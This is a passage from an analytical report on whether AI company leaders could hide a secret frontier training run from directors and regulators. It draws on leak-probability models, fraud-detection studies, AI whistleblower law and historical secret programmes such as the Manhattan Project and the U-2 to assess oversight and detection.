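| 100 | 1 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1.2% | 41% |
| 130,000 | 3 | 71% | 95% |

The estimate of p is too weak to support conclusions about how likely a secret run is to stay secret. Taken at face value, it would give a team of 100 a 99.96 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year, and nearly 13,000 people could do so with a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

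Its biggest flaw is that it counts the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 in the PRISM case, though most of them probably knew nothing about the programme, as Grimes acknowledges. He deliberately chose large numbers to get a lower limit for p, which suited his argument that even very discreet conspirators would fail. But judging whether a small group would succeed requires a realistic value, and a lower limit can be badly misleading. If only 300 people had really known about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher, and a group of 100 would have about a 4 per cent chance of exposure in a year.

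Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the sample may make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that never did. Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough to make a conspiracy fail. People often ignore or disbelieve a leak, and a conspiracy may need to stay hidden only until it has achieved its aim. A leader who wanted a model for a few months might not care if the run was exposed two years later.

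Hagen also discusses a criticism by the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported misconduct in the FBI's laboratory that he had taken no part in. Hagen replies that these people did at least work inside the institutions concerned. This distinction matters for a secret training run because the formula counts only people who are in on the secret. Much of the danger to the leaders would come from colleagues who don't know the secret but might notice missing chips or an unexplained project. Their number depends on who can see the records and could be large even if the training team were tiny.

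Readers also found mathematical problems. Soon after publication, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) pointed out that the formula was wrong for groups whose size changes over time. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this and noted that the results for constant-size groups were unaffected. Another reader in the same discussion as nmrqip objected that three cases could not establish a general value of p when the value from one was more than fifty times the others.

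For large groups, the formula's result also depends on the choice of time unit. The yearly rate can never exceed one, so the chance of exposure within a year can never exceed 63 per cent, even if a million people know. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the model to the pandemic and converted p to a weekly rate. Using that rate would raise the chance of exposure over three years for the 130,000 people in the table from 71 to 79 per cent. For groups of a hundred or fewer, the difference is negligible.

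The model supports the modest conclusion that the size of the group matters a great deal to whether a secret gets out. It can't be used to estimate how likely fifty well-paid AI researchers are to talk.

### Who uncovers corporate wrongdoing

Records of real fraud give a better idea of where exposure comes from. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about cases they have investigated. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, internal audit 15 per cent and external audit only about 2 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so they were the source in roughly a quarter of all cases. Customers supplied another 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent, which is some reason to think a cloud provider's staff might speak up.

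The typical fraud lasted a year before anyone detected it. The median was 11 months in organisations with a formal way to report misconduct and 17 months in those without one. That gap doesn't prove that formal reporting systems speed up detection, since organisations that have them may be better run in other ways. A 100-day training run could finish well within either period.

Most of these cases also involve much less money than a frontier training run, with a median loss of $104,000. ACFE defines occupational fraud as misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment, so an executive who took chips for a private model would fit the definition, but one who secretly trained a model for the company might not.

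Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied cases closer in scale: 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| The media | 13% |
| Regulators outside finance | 13% |
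| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Auditors caught a larger share of the frauds here than in ACFE's survey, probably because these were frauds in the accounts of large listed companies, which is what auditors look for. Their share rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

Employees, industry regulators and analysts had an advantage because they came across relevant information in their normal work, whereas an outside lawyer or the SEC had to look for it. Money also made a difference. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The US government pays for much of health care, and people who report fraud against it can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. The successful claimants in the study received $46.7 million on average. An AI researcher who reported a secret run to the board could expect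 no such reward unless the run also involved an offence that carried one.

All these figures come from frauds that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's auditor. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them closely. Earlier research had found that these companies were no more prone to misreporting than others. So if more of their old frauds came to light than other companies' did, the extra scrutiny was probably the reason, and the difference showed how much fraud usually goes unnoticed.

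Only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, by one estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from 24 to 45 per cent. The true share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny used to make the estimate may have missed some frauds. The estimate covers misleading statements to investors, which leave a false document for someone to find. Nobody has a comparable figure for secret projects that are lawful and correctly recorded, but there is little reason to expect the share that comes to light to be higher.

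### What happens to people who speak

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studies individual whistleblowers to help governments design a reporting office for AI. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers since 1970. At least 90 per cent were insiders, and roughly four fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 per cent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons.

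Only four of the 30 reported anonymously, and two of those later lost their anonymity. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the 30 faced retaliation; gaps in the records prevent a more exact figure. Harassment and unjust dismissal were the most common forms, and about half of the whistleblowers' careers suffered. In the earlier corporate study, 82 per cent of the employees who gave their names similarly said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

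Beri and Baker stress that the sample favours famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. Anonymous informants seldom become famous, so the share of all whistleblowers who are anonymous is probably higher than 13 per cent. We can also learn little from the sample about people who noticed something and kept quiet.

Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent ended up going to an outsider. Many spoke despite fearing retaliation or doubting that anyone would act. A hidden run would give people more reason for that doubt, because internal reports normally go up through the managers who might be hiding it. An engineer would need to know how to reach a director without going through the chief executive's office.

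At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, but most people near a secret run would not. A compute planner who had seen only an odd allocation would risk their career on a suspicion by reporting it, and the company could truthfully reply that confidential projects are normal.

AI staff also have a lot to lose by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. So some AI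 researchers will speak even when they could lose a lot. But those who signed the letter were warning about risks that they already understood and that many people were discussing publicly.

Whistleblower programmes, unlike the chip sensors described earlier, need no new technology. Baker and colleagues list them, along with staff interviews, among six ways to verify an international agreement on AI. They warn that a programme's effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A programme would therefore work poorly against a secret training run carried out by ten trusted people with the help of AI agents, because the accomplices would be few and likely to stay loyal.

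### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. They leave out anyone who reports something dangerous or deceitful but legal, as the 13 letter-writers complained. The table compares the main protections for AI staff in late 2026.

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Would it cover a lawful secret run? |
|---|---|---|---|
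| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Only if the run seemed that dangerous |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected breach of a statute, rule or regulation | Probably not |
| Federal securities law | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud on investors or a breach of SEC rules | Only if the company seemed to have misled investors |
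| European Union law | Workers, contractors and former staff | A suspected breach of the AI Act or certain other EU laws | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to deal with a substantial danger from AI | Only if the run seemed that dangerous |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bars developers from punishing covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. But the Act defines covered employees narrowly. The definition probably includes a safety evaluator who discovered an unknown model, but not a compute planner or an accountant.

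The danger also has to be severe. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. Hiding a model from the board would not by itself meet that definition. An employee might have a stronger case under the other part of the act. If the company had left a dangerous internal model out of the risk summaries it must send to the state, the run would no longer be lawful, and the act would cover a report about it.

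SB 53's rule on internal reporting channels may be its most useful part for exposing a secret run. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously, and must pass the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. An evaluator could therefore reach the board without the chief executive's help, if whoever runs the channel is independent enough to pass the report on.

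An employee who reported only that the chief executive had deceived the board would have weaker legal protection. California's general whistleblower law protects reports about breaches of statutes, rules and regulations. A court might decide that this doesn't include breaches of the officers' duty to inform the board, because that duty comes from court rulings.

Anthropic's employees gained the protection of federal securities law when the company went public. An employee who learned that executives were hiding a model from the board's safety committee could reasonably suspect fraud on investors. OpenAI had not gone public, so its staff had less legal protection. Such protection may not change behaviour much, however. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections Congress introduced after Enron had led more employees to expose fraud, although their data ended only two years later.

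In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a channel through which people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has expressly protected people who report breaches of the act. But a secret internal run might not break the act, because the act excludes research models. A worker who reported the run could still have protection if they reasonably but wrongly believed it broke the act.

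Congress has not decided whether to change any of this. In August 2026, Sayidali and her co-authors were still urging it to widen the federal whistleblower proposals. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter to the Senate (ARI (2026)) that cited several recent whistleblower accounts as a reason for binding safety rules. The letter listed whistleblower protection among the measures that deserved attention but left it out of its minimum request. The same month, Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on a proposal to have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Mandatory disclosure could help staff indirectly, because they could report a hidden run as a breach if the company was required to disclose it.

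Either of two draft federal bills could also remove SB 53's protections without replacing them, depending on the final wording. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws.

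Without waiting for Congress, a board could promise in writing that any employee or contractor may ask the audit committee whether the directors know about a project, and that nobody will face retaliation for asking. A compute planner who had seen only an odd allocation could then ask about it without accusing anyone.

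## How the Manhattan Project's money and size were concealed

Governments have kept projects much larger than a training run from the people who paid for them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most members of Congress approved the money without knowing its purpose. Wartime papers show that many outsiders noticed the project, although it is often cited as proof that leaders can hide almost anything. The papers also show that those who asked about it usually settled for an assurance from someone they trusted.

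### From $6,000 to $2 billion

The government's first spending was $6,000 in February 1940, for experiments with uranium and graphite at Columbia University, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the programme. The committee in charge belonged to the Bureau of Standards, a small government physics laboratory, so Congress was already supporting the research without knowing it, as Pry (2010) points out in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*.

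In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, his head of wartime research, that money for a larger effort could come from a special source meant for unusual purposes. At the time, Bush's office drew on emergency funds that the president could personally assign. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a $90 million plan and gave the construction work to the Army Corps of Engineers. That December he approved full-scale plants based on a report from Bush that itemised $500 million, about a quarter of what the government eventually spent.

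The Army then paid for most of the project from two broad headings in the War Department's budget. "Engineer Service, Army" covered the work of the Corps of Engineers, and "Expediting Production" was meant to speed up the manufacture of munitions. Wartime appropriations were huge sums with few separate items, so a member of Congress who read the bill would have found no line for a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later explained that its plans changed too fast for a regular budget and that the War Department allotted him money as he needed it.

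This arrangement stopped working when the project needed more money than Congress had already approved. Its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the financial year beginning in July 1944. That was only about 1 per cent of the War Department's annual spending, and a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have been roughly the same share of OpenAI's research and development cost in 2025. But the Army had to ask for new funds, and the project's leaders concluded that they would have to tell someone in Congress why.

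The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, which closely follows the Army's official history, describes the two congressional briefings. On 18 February 1944, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the House leaders of both parties. They explained the project's history and cost, the bomb's likely power and its place in the war. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) names the same seven members of Congress.

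Rayburn would learn in advance where the requests would appear in the bill. He and the other two House leaders would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question them. Congress authorised $800 million in 1944, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the journalist Catie Edmondson. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) reports that the historian Barton Bernstein has criticised Edmondson's article on the funding for making errors and presenting well-known history as a discovery.

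Later recollections make Congress sound very docile. In 1947 Senator Millard Tydings recalled that Marshall had asked a committee to give him a billion dollars without asking questions, and that the committee had asked only whether a billion would be enough. Groves wrote in his memoir that the House leaders had thought the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation. Wellerstein warns in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Groves's later recollections are self-justifying and need heavy scepticism. A memo from February 1945 makes the project's relationship with Congress look less comfortable.

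### The people who noticed

Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, dealt with Congress on the project's behalf. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), he told Stimson that getting the money while keeping the secret had been "a constant problem". Members of Congress had been hearing about the project from their constituents. By then it employed 120,000 people, recruiters were struggling to find more, and there were rumours of great waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported that Congress was growing impatient with the project's size and cost, and with the War Department's refusal to explain it.

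Senator Harry Truman had asked about it much earlier. He chaired a committee that investigated waste in war production, and in 1943 its staff came across a vast, unexplained plant near Pasco, Washington. This was Hanford, where the project would make plutonium. When Stimson and Truman spoke by telephone on 17 June, Stimson said that he knew all about the plant and that it was part of a very important secret development. Truman answered, "you won't have to say another word to me."

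The assurance didn't hold for long. Within a month Truman wrote to a friend, a federal judge in Washington state, that the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. Later that year a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in the state. Patterson recalled that the committee once decided to visit Pasco and that the War Department refused to allow it. In March 1944 Truman asked Stimson to let one of his staff look into complaints of waste there. Stimson refused again and called him "a nuisance and a pretty untrustworthy man" in his diary. Truman had the power to hold hearings and demand testimony, but he let the matter drop until after the war.

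Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who sat on the House subcommittee that handled the Army's money, was harder to put off. He too had heard stories of waste, but Patterson talked him out of visiting the project around the beginning of 1944. A year later, the "Expediting Production" heading ran short of money, and the War Department had to ask a House subcommittee for permission to transfer funds from elsewhere in its budget. In a closed session, officials disclosed that they had spent $1.2 billion on the project but declined to answer several other questions. Engel then threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more.

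On 24 February 1945 Patterson and Groves met Engel and two other congressmen. Patterson told them that he didn't know the nature of the project, but that Bush and other highly qualified people supported it and some of the country's best companies were doing the work. One of the other congressmen, John Taber, suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the cost of land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this to Stimson because he thought it would satisfy Engel for the time being.

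Engel could receive an accurate breakdown like that and still learn nothing about the bomb. He had asked whether the Army was wasting money, and he got an answer to that question. A director of an AI company who is given a breakdown of research spending into chips, electricity and salaries is in much the same position.

Stimson and Taber eventually persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, in return for a promise that he could visit part of the project. In May 1945 Groves escorted Engel, Taber and three other members around the uranium plants in Tennessee for two days. They went home satisfied and supported the next budget request.

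In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in a memo that spending was approaching $2 billion with no definite assurance of a result, and that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Byrnes admitted he knew little about the project. He proposed a review by a few scientists who had no part in it, because even eminent scientists might rather continue a project than admit it had failed. Stimson thought the memo was nervous and rather silly. He answered it by showing Roosevelt a list of the scientists already at work, four of whom had won Nobel Prizes. The list was evidence of their ability, but Byrnes had asked for independent reviewers. Roosevelt died four weeks later, and the outside review never took place.

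The project needed silver to make electrical conductors for the giant magnets at one of its uranium plants, because copper was scarce. In August 1942 Colonel Kenneth Nichols, later Groves's deputy, asked Daniel Bell, the Under Secretary of the Treasury, for thousands of tons. The Treasury agreed to lend the silver after Stimson wrote that it was for a secret war project, and the loan eventually reached about 14,700 tons. Groves wrote in his memoir that the Treasury continued to list the silver in its daily balance sheet. Because the Army had borrowed the silver, its value of more than $300 million did not count as project spending, and anyone who judged the project's size from its spending would have missed it. Similarly, an accountant looking for new invoices would miss a training run on chips the company had already rented.

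These people all knew the project existed. They stopped asking about it because someone of high standing told them it was important and that the president had approved it.

### Audits by people inside the secret

Despite the secrecy, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the project's payments on site during the war. In 1946 its head, Lindsay Warren, told a Senate committee that his auditors had kept the audit up to date and had found the spending remarkably clean. The Army also kept careful records of the borrowed silver and returned the last of it in 1970.

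In late 1942 a committee of outside experts reviewed the engineering and compared the competing methods of making bomb material. Groves and his colleagues used its findings when they asked Roosevelt to approve the plants. Patterson later sent his assistant Jack Madigan to look into the project. By Groves's account, Madigan reported that if the project succeeded, nobody would investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else for years.

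These checks could show that the Army had received what it paid for, but not that the people entitled to decide had approved the purpose (in this case, the president had). An ordinary audit of an AI company has the same limit. Still, wartime officials could let auditors into the atomic bomb project, so a chief executive can hardly argue that an unreleased model is too sensitive for the audit committee's own adviser to examine.

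Groves did, however, limit others' access to the written record. Officials delivered progress reports to Roosevelt by hand and then returned them to Groves, whose office held the only collection. An investigator who wanted to compare what Roosevelt had been told with what had happened would have had to ask Groves for the papers.

### What the workers could see

In April 1945 the Tennessee site alone had about 47,000 people operating its plants and 32,000 still building them, according to Groves. Most knew only about the work at their own site, and generally didn't know what their building made. Under the project's security rules, each person received only the information needed for the job, and employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Workers at the plant with the silver magnets received a plausible but false account of the process and its product.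 The project also limited what suppliers knew, and they often saw only part of an order.

*Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that no more than a few dozen people had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. The leak formula's result for 130,000 people assumes that all of them knew the secret, so it doesn't apply here.

Scientists complained that the compartments slowed them down. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if people in different compartments could have combined what they knew. No one can test that figure, and Groves believed the compartments made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work. But the restrictions led at least one leading physicist, Edward Condon, to leave the Los Alamos laboratory after about a month. He said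 they were like working "with three hands tied behind your back".

A Manhattan Project plant operator could keep a gauge's needle in the right range without knowing what the machine did. An AI company could similarly keep the technicians who replace broken chips from knowing what the chips were being used for, but it couldn't hide this from the team training the model.

### Leaks and spies

The project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and leaked information. They also read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that might reveal the work. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. Most complied, though they were not required to.

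Some stories still got out. A Spokane newspaper and the wire services picked up the *Washington Post* column. At about the same time, several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's military draft, who had mentioned secret production in the state of a weapon that might end the war. Censors had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a mysterious closed city in New Mexico and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its chief scientist. All three stories correctly reported that a large, secret project existed, but they did little damage because few readers could tell what it was and the censors discouraged other journalists from following up.

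Soviet intelligence learned far more. By early 1943 American agents knew that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. By the spring of 1944 a Soviet agent had collected much technical information from the project's laboratory in Chicago. In April 1945 Groves assured Stimson that American investigators were watching these efforts carefully. But the most damaging spies were at Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the Army machinist David Greenglass were giving away details of the bomb. The project's investigators learned of the espionage there only after the war.

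Secrecy measures could themselves draw attention to the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

The project stayed secret from Germany, Japan and most of the American public, but not from the Soviet Union, which had recruited people inside it. Truman served as vice-president for almost three months without being told what the project was building. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president. The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Wellerstein recounts that Groves was relieved that Truman "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent".

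### How far the comparison goes

Much of this secrecy depended on powers that a company lacks. Editors kept quiet because the country was at war. When investigators identified the suspects at Berkeley, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted some into posts where it could watch them. After an officer took secret papers from the Chicago laboratory, the Army sent him to the Pacific. An AI company can dismiss an employee or sue over a confidentiality agreement, but the person can still talk to a reporter or a regulator.

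The overseers were also unusually willing to defer. Pry attributes much of their cooperation to wartime unity and personal respect for Stimson, and suggests that today's partisanship might prevent such cooperation now. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* says more firmly that nobody could now keep such a project secret from Congress and the press. Congress has continued to fund secret programmes since 1945, but under standing arrangements. A company's directors may defer to a successful founder as readily as Truman deferred to Stimson. But they can be sued for ignoring warnings, and a founder who wants to deceive them can't truthfully claim that a higher authority has approved the project.

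Roosevelt authorised the Manhattan Project, Stimson supervised it, and the leaders of both parties in Congress knew about it from 1944. A closer parallel to a secret training project would be Groves building the bomb without telling Roosevelt or Stimson, and nothing in the record suggests that he could have done so. The project is good evidence that an organisation's top authorities can hide something from the people below them, but weaker evidence that executives can hide something from the authorities above them.

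In other respects, an AI company's leaders would find secrecy easier. The Manhattan Project had to acquire 59,000 acres in Tennessee and 430,000 in Washington state, move the people who lived there, and house tens of thousands of workers. Congress learned of the project through court cases over the land seizures and gossip caused by the labour shortage. An AI laboratory already owns or rents its clusters, and its neighbours, suppliers and directors expect them to be in use. A training run on existing chips would create almost none of the traces that Truman and Engel noticed.

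A training run would also end much sooner than the Manhattan Project did. At least fifteen months passed between Engel's first request to see the project and his visit.

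## What later secret government programs show about hidden budgets

The Manhattan Project's leaders improvised their secret funding in wartime. Within four years of the war's end, Congress had made secret spending permanent. Americans call this spending the black budget, and officials keep its purpose, and sometimes its amount, from the public. The later programmes are a closer match for a company than the Manhattan Project was, because they ran in peacetime under standing overseers, some of whom were surprised by what they found.

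### How secret spending became routine

The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 lets the CIA spend money without following the usual laws on government funds. For "objects of a confidential, extraordinary, or emergency nature" (U.S. Code, 2018), the director's signed certificate is a sufficient voucher, so an auditor who asks for the papers behind a payment may get only that certificate. The current text of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code also requires the director to notify Congress's intelligence committees within 30 days of some novel and significant spending.

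Spending without vouchers also limits how many people learn of a project. According to the CIA's history of the U-2 spy plane, the agency could skip competitive bidding, so fewer companies heard about the work.

The Pentagon developed its own version, the special access program, a compartment with stricter entry rules than ordinary classified work. Officials removed many of these programs' contracts from the Defense Investigative Service's periodic inspections and called them "carve-outs." In 1983 the GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated that there were probably several thousand carve-outs but had no exact count. Later in the decade, Congress required the president to report on each special access program every year, according to the Congressional Research Service (1989).

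In August 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of the intelligence agencies' budget, which the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The budget totaled $52.6 billion for that year. The government had been publishing the total since 2007, so the new information was how the agencies divided it. Anthropic's annualized compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026 was about three quarters of the 2013 intelligence budget, before adjusting for inflation.

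No company has an equivalent of the 1949 act. A chief executive's signature may authorise a payment, but the company must still keep accurate records of it. The closest equivalent would be a large reserve that one executive can spend without explaining each item, and directors can check whether they have approved one.

### Four programmes and their covers

| Programme | Money | Cover | Who knew | How it came out |
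|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 spy plane, from 1954 | $35 million to start | Weather research | The president, senior officials, a few members of Congress | The Soviet Union shot one down in 1960 |
| CORONA spy satellites, from 1958 | Commonly put at about $850 million in all | Discoverer, a scientific programme | The president, senior officials, cleared contractors | The government declassified it in 1995 |
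| *Glomar Explorer*, a salvage ship, from about 1970 | Estimates run from $350 million to $800 million | Howard Hughes's seabed mining | The president, senior officials, some Hughes managers and contractors | A burglary and press reports, 1974 to 1975 |
| Spy-satellite headquarters, from 1990 | $310 million to $347 million | Offices for Rockwell, a defence contractor | Congressional committees, in part | A Senate audit in 1994 |

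President Dwight Eisenhower approved the U-2, a plane meant to photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet, in November 1954. According to the CIA's history of the program (1992), Richard Bissell, the official in charge, asked a meeting of Air Force leaders who would pay for the airframes. Nobody answered, and they all looked at him. He turned to the CIA's Contingency Reserve Fund, from which Eisenhower released $35 million, roughly $430 million in 2026 prices and more than twice the cost of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run.

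Lockheed agreed to build 20 aircraft for $22.5 million and eventually charged about $19 million. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of the U-2* (2013) describes how Bissell wrote a cheque for $1.25 million and mailed it to the home of Lockheed's chief engineer, Kelly Johnson, before the two sides signed the formal contract. Bissell's project had its own finance, contract and security staff, and the CIA kept the project's funding apart from the agency's regular accounts. If a single project at a company had all of these, a director might reasonably ask why.

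The U-2 program still left traces. Johnson took 25 engineers off other Lockheed projects and could not tell their supervisors why. The Air Force supplied engines from its existing orders because a separate contract might have exposed the project. Anyone reading those orders would have seen only engines for known aircraft, but someone counting deliveries could have found some missing.

James Baker, who designed lenses for the U-2, worked for the CIA, the Air Force and the Smithsonian Institution at the same time. A CIA official told him to do the U-2 work in the open and leave the documents unclassified, because special security measures would attract attention. An investigator who looked only for restricted projects would have missed the U-2 work.

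In early 1956 the CIA's director briefed two senators and two representatives on the U-2 spy plane. One of them was John Taber, who had helped calm Congress about the atomic bomb in 1945. Soviet radar tracked the first flights over Soviet territory that July, and the Soviet government protested. The American public didn't learn of the plane until a Soviet missile brought one down on 1 May 1960. American officials said that a weather aircraft had strayed off course, but this cover story collapsed when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that he had the pilot alive.

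CORONA needed a more elaborate cover because nobody can hide a rocket launch. The Air Force announced a series of satellites called Discoverer, which it said would test equipment and carry biological experiments. The CIA covertly bought the cameras, while the Pentagon openly paid for the rockets. The first dozen flights failed in public, which caused some embarrassment, but the cover story accounted for the launches, the spacecraft and the capsules that came back by parachute.

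In 1964 farm workers in Venezuela found a CORONA capsule that had landed in the wrong place, and pictures of it reached the press. American officials described it as a stray space experiment and bought it back. CORONA flew until 1972 and stayed officially secret for another 23 years. By then many people outside the government, and certainly the Soviet Union, knew that the United States photographed other countries from orbit, but they didn't know the details.

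The *Glomar Explorer* was a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* says the agency asked the billionaire Howard Hughes to pose as the ship's owner and say it would mine the seabed. According to a 1974 memo to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, quoted by Gizmodo, the agency chose deep-ocean mining as the cover because the industry was young and potentially quite profitable. Few outsiders knew what a mining ship should look like. The project's cost is uncertain. The Black Vault's *Project Azorian* gives $800 million, but that figure is at the high end of the range and is not well documented.

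In June 1974 burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles. Hughes's staff feared that the burglars had taken a memo about the ship, so the CIA told the FBI, which told the local police. More people therefore learned the secret because the CIA was trying to protect it. The *Los Angeles Times* printed a partly mistaken account in February 1975. The CIA's director persuaded several editors not to publish the story, and they held it until a columnist broadcast it on 18 March. Seymour Hersh's fuller report appeared in the *New York Times* the next day. Aid's *Project Azorian* introduces White House records of how President Gerald Ford and his cabinet reacted to the leaks.

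By then the ship had already raised part of the submarine, but the exposure stopped a second attempt.

The cover also led Los Angeles County to try to tax the ship as Hughes's property, and the federal government had to tell a court that it was the real owner.

### The headquarters and the unspent money

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which buys and operates American spy satellites, was an officially secret agency until 1992. In 1990 a subsidiary of Rockwell bought 68 acres for it near Dulles Airport in Virginia, and contractors began building a complex of about a million square feet. The Virginian-Pilot reported that a single sign outside the gate read only "Rockwell".

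*Westfields* (Moreno, 2015), a history from the NRO's own research centre, traces the Senate intelligence committee's inquiry into the project to January 1994, when a committee staff member noticed the site on the way to the airport. He knew from a briefing that there were four buildings, but their size astonished him. The committee sent auditors, who found a budget of $347 million, according to the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994). The only firm total the senators had received before was $186 million, in a 1992 briefing, and the two figures may not have covered the same things.

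In August 1994 President Bill Clinton declassified the project and the senators called a press conference. Associated Press' *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators* (1994) overstated the secrecy when it described the complex as "unknown to its congressional overseers". The NRO's former director had written 22 letters to the committees about the building, and Congress had approved money for the reorganisation that led to it. The chairman of the House intelligence committee defended the agencies in the Congressional Record (1994) against the charge of deceiving Congress. A joint CIA and Pentagon review also found no intent to mislead, although its members came from the organisations under criticism. The House chairman's view carries more weight, since his committee was among those supposedly deceived.

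The review did find that the NRO had presented its figures inconsistently and in less detail than for other construction projects. The agency had also failed to list the building as a "new initiative", a heading that should have prompted questions. At a Senate hearing, James Woolsey, the CIA's director, pointed out that the senators had never asked for the total cost. John Warner, the committee's vice-chairman, replied that they shouldn't have to act as investigators. A company's directors could easily end up in the same argument if they approved every stage of a project without a figure for its total cost.

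A building caused this trouble even though satellites cost far more. The NRO's former director, who had once worked for the House committee, said the committee's members didn't know what billions for satellites meant but "all think they understand real estate". A training run is more like the satellites, because non-specialists would find it hard to judge what the spending meant.

The Senate's questions about the building led to the discovery that the NRO had built up unspent funds. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that a Senate aide called these funds a "pot of gold" and that congressional staff believed some of the money had gone into the headquarters. Congress had provided the funds for satellite work in later years, a practice known as forward funding. Separate programmes had kept their own surpluses, and senior officials had lost track of the total. Early reports put the total at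 more than $1 billion, and by 1996 investigators had raised the estimate to nearly $4 billion. In February 1996, the CIA's director removed the NRO's two top officials.

The headquarters had at least appeared in the NRO's budget requests. Money left over from earlier years was harder to oversee because it needed no new request. An AI company's directors face a similar problem with computing capacity the company has already bought. In both cases, someone outside the individual projects has to add up what each one is holding but not using.

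### When secrecy kept bad news from the top

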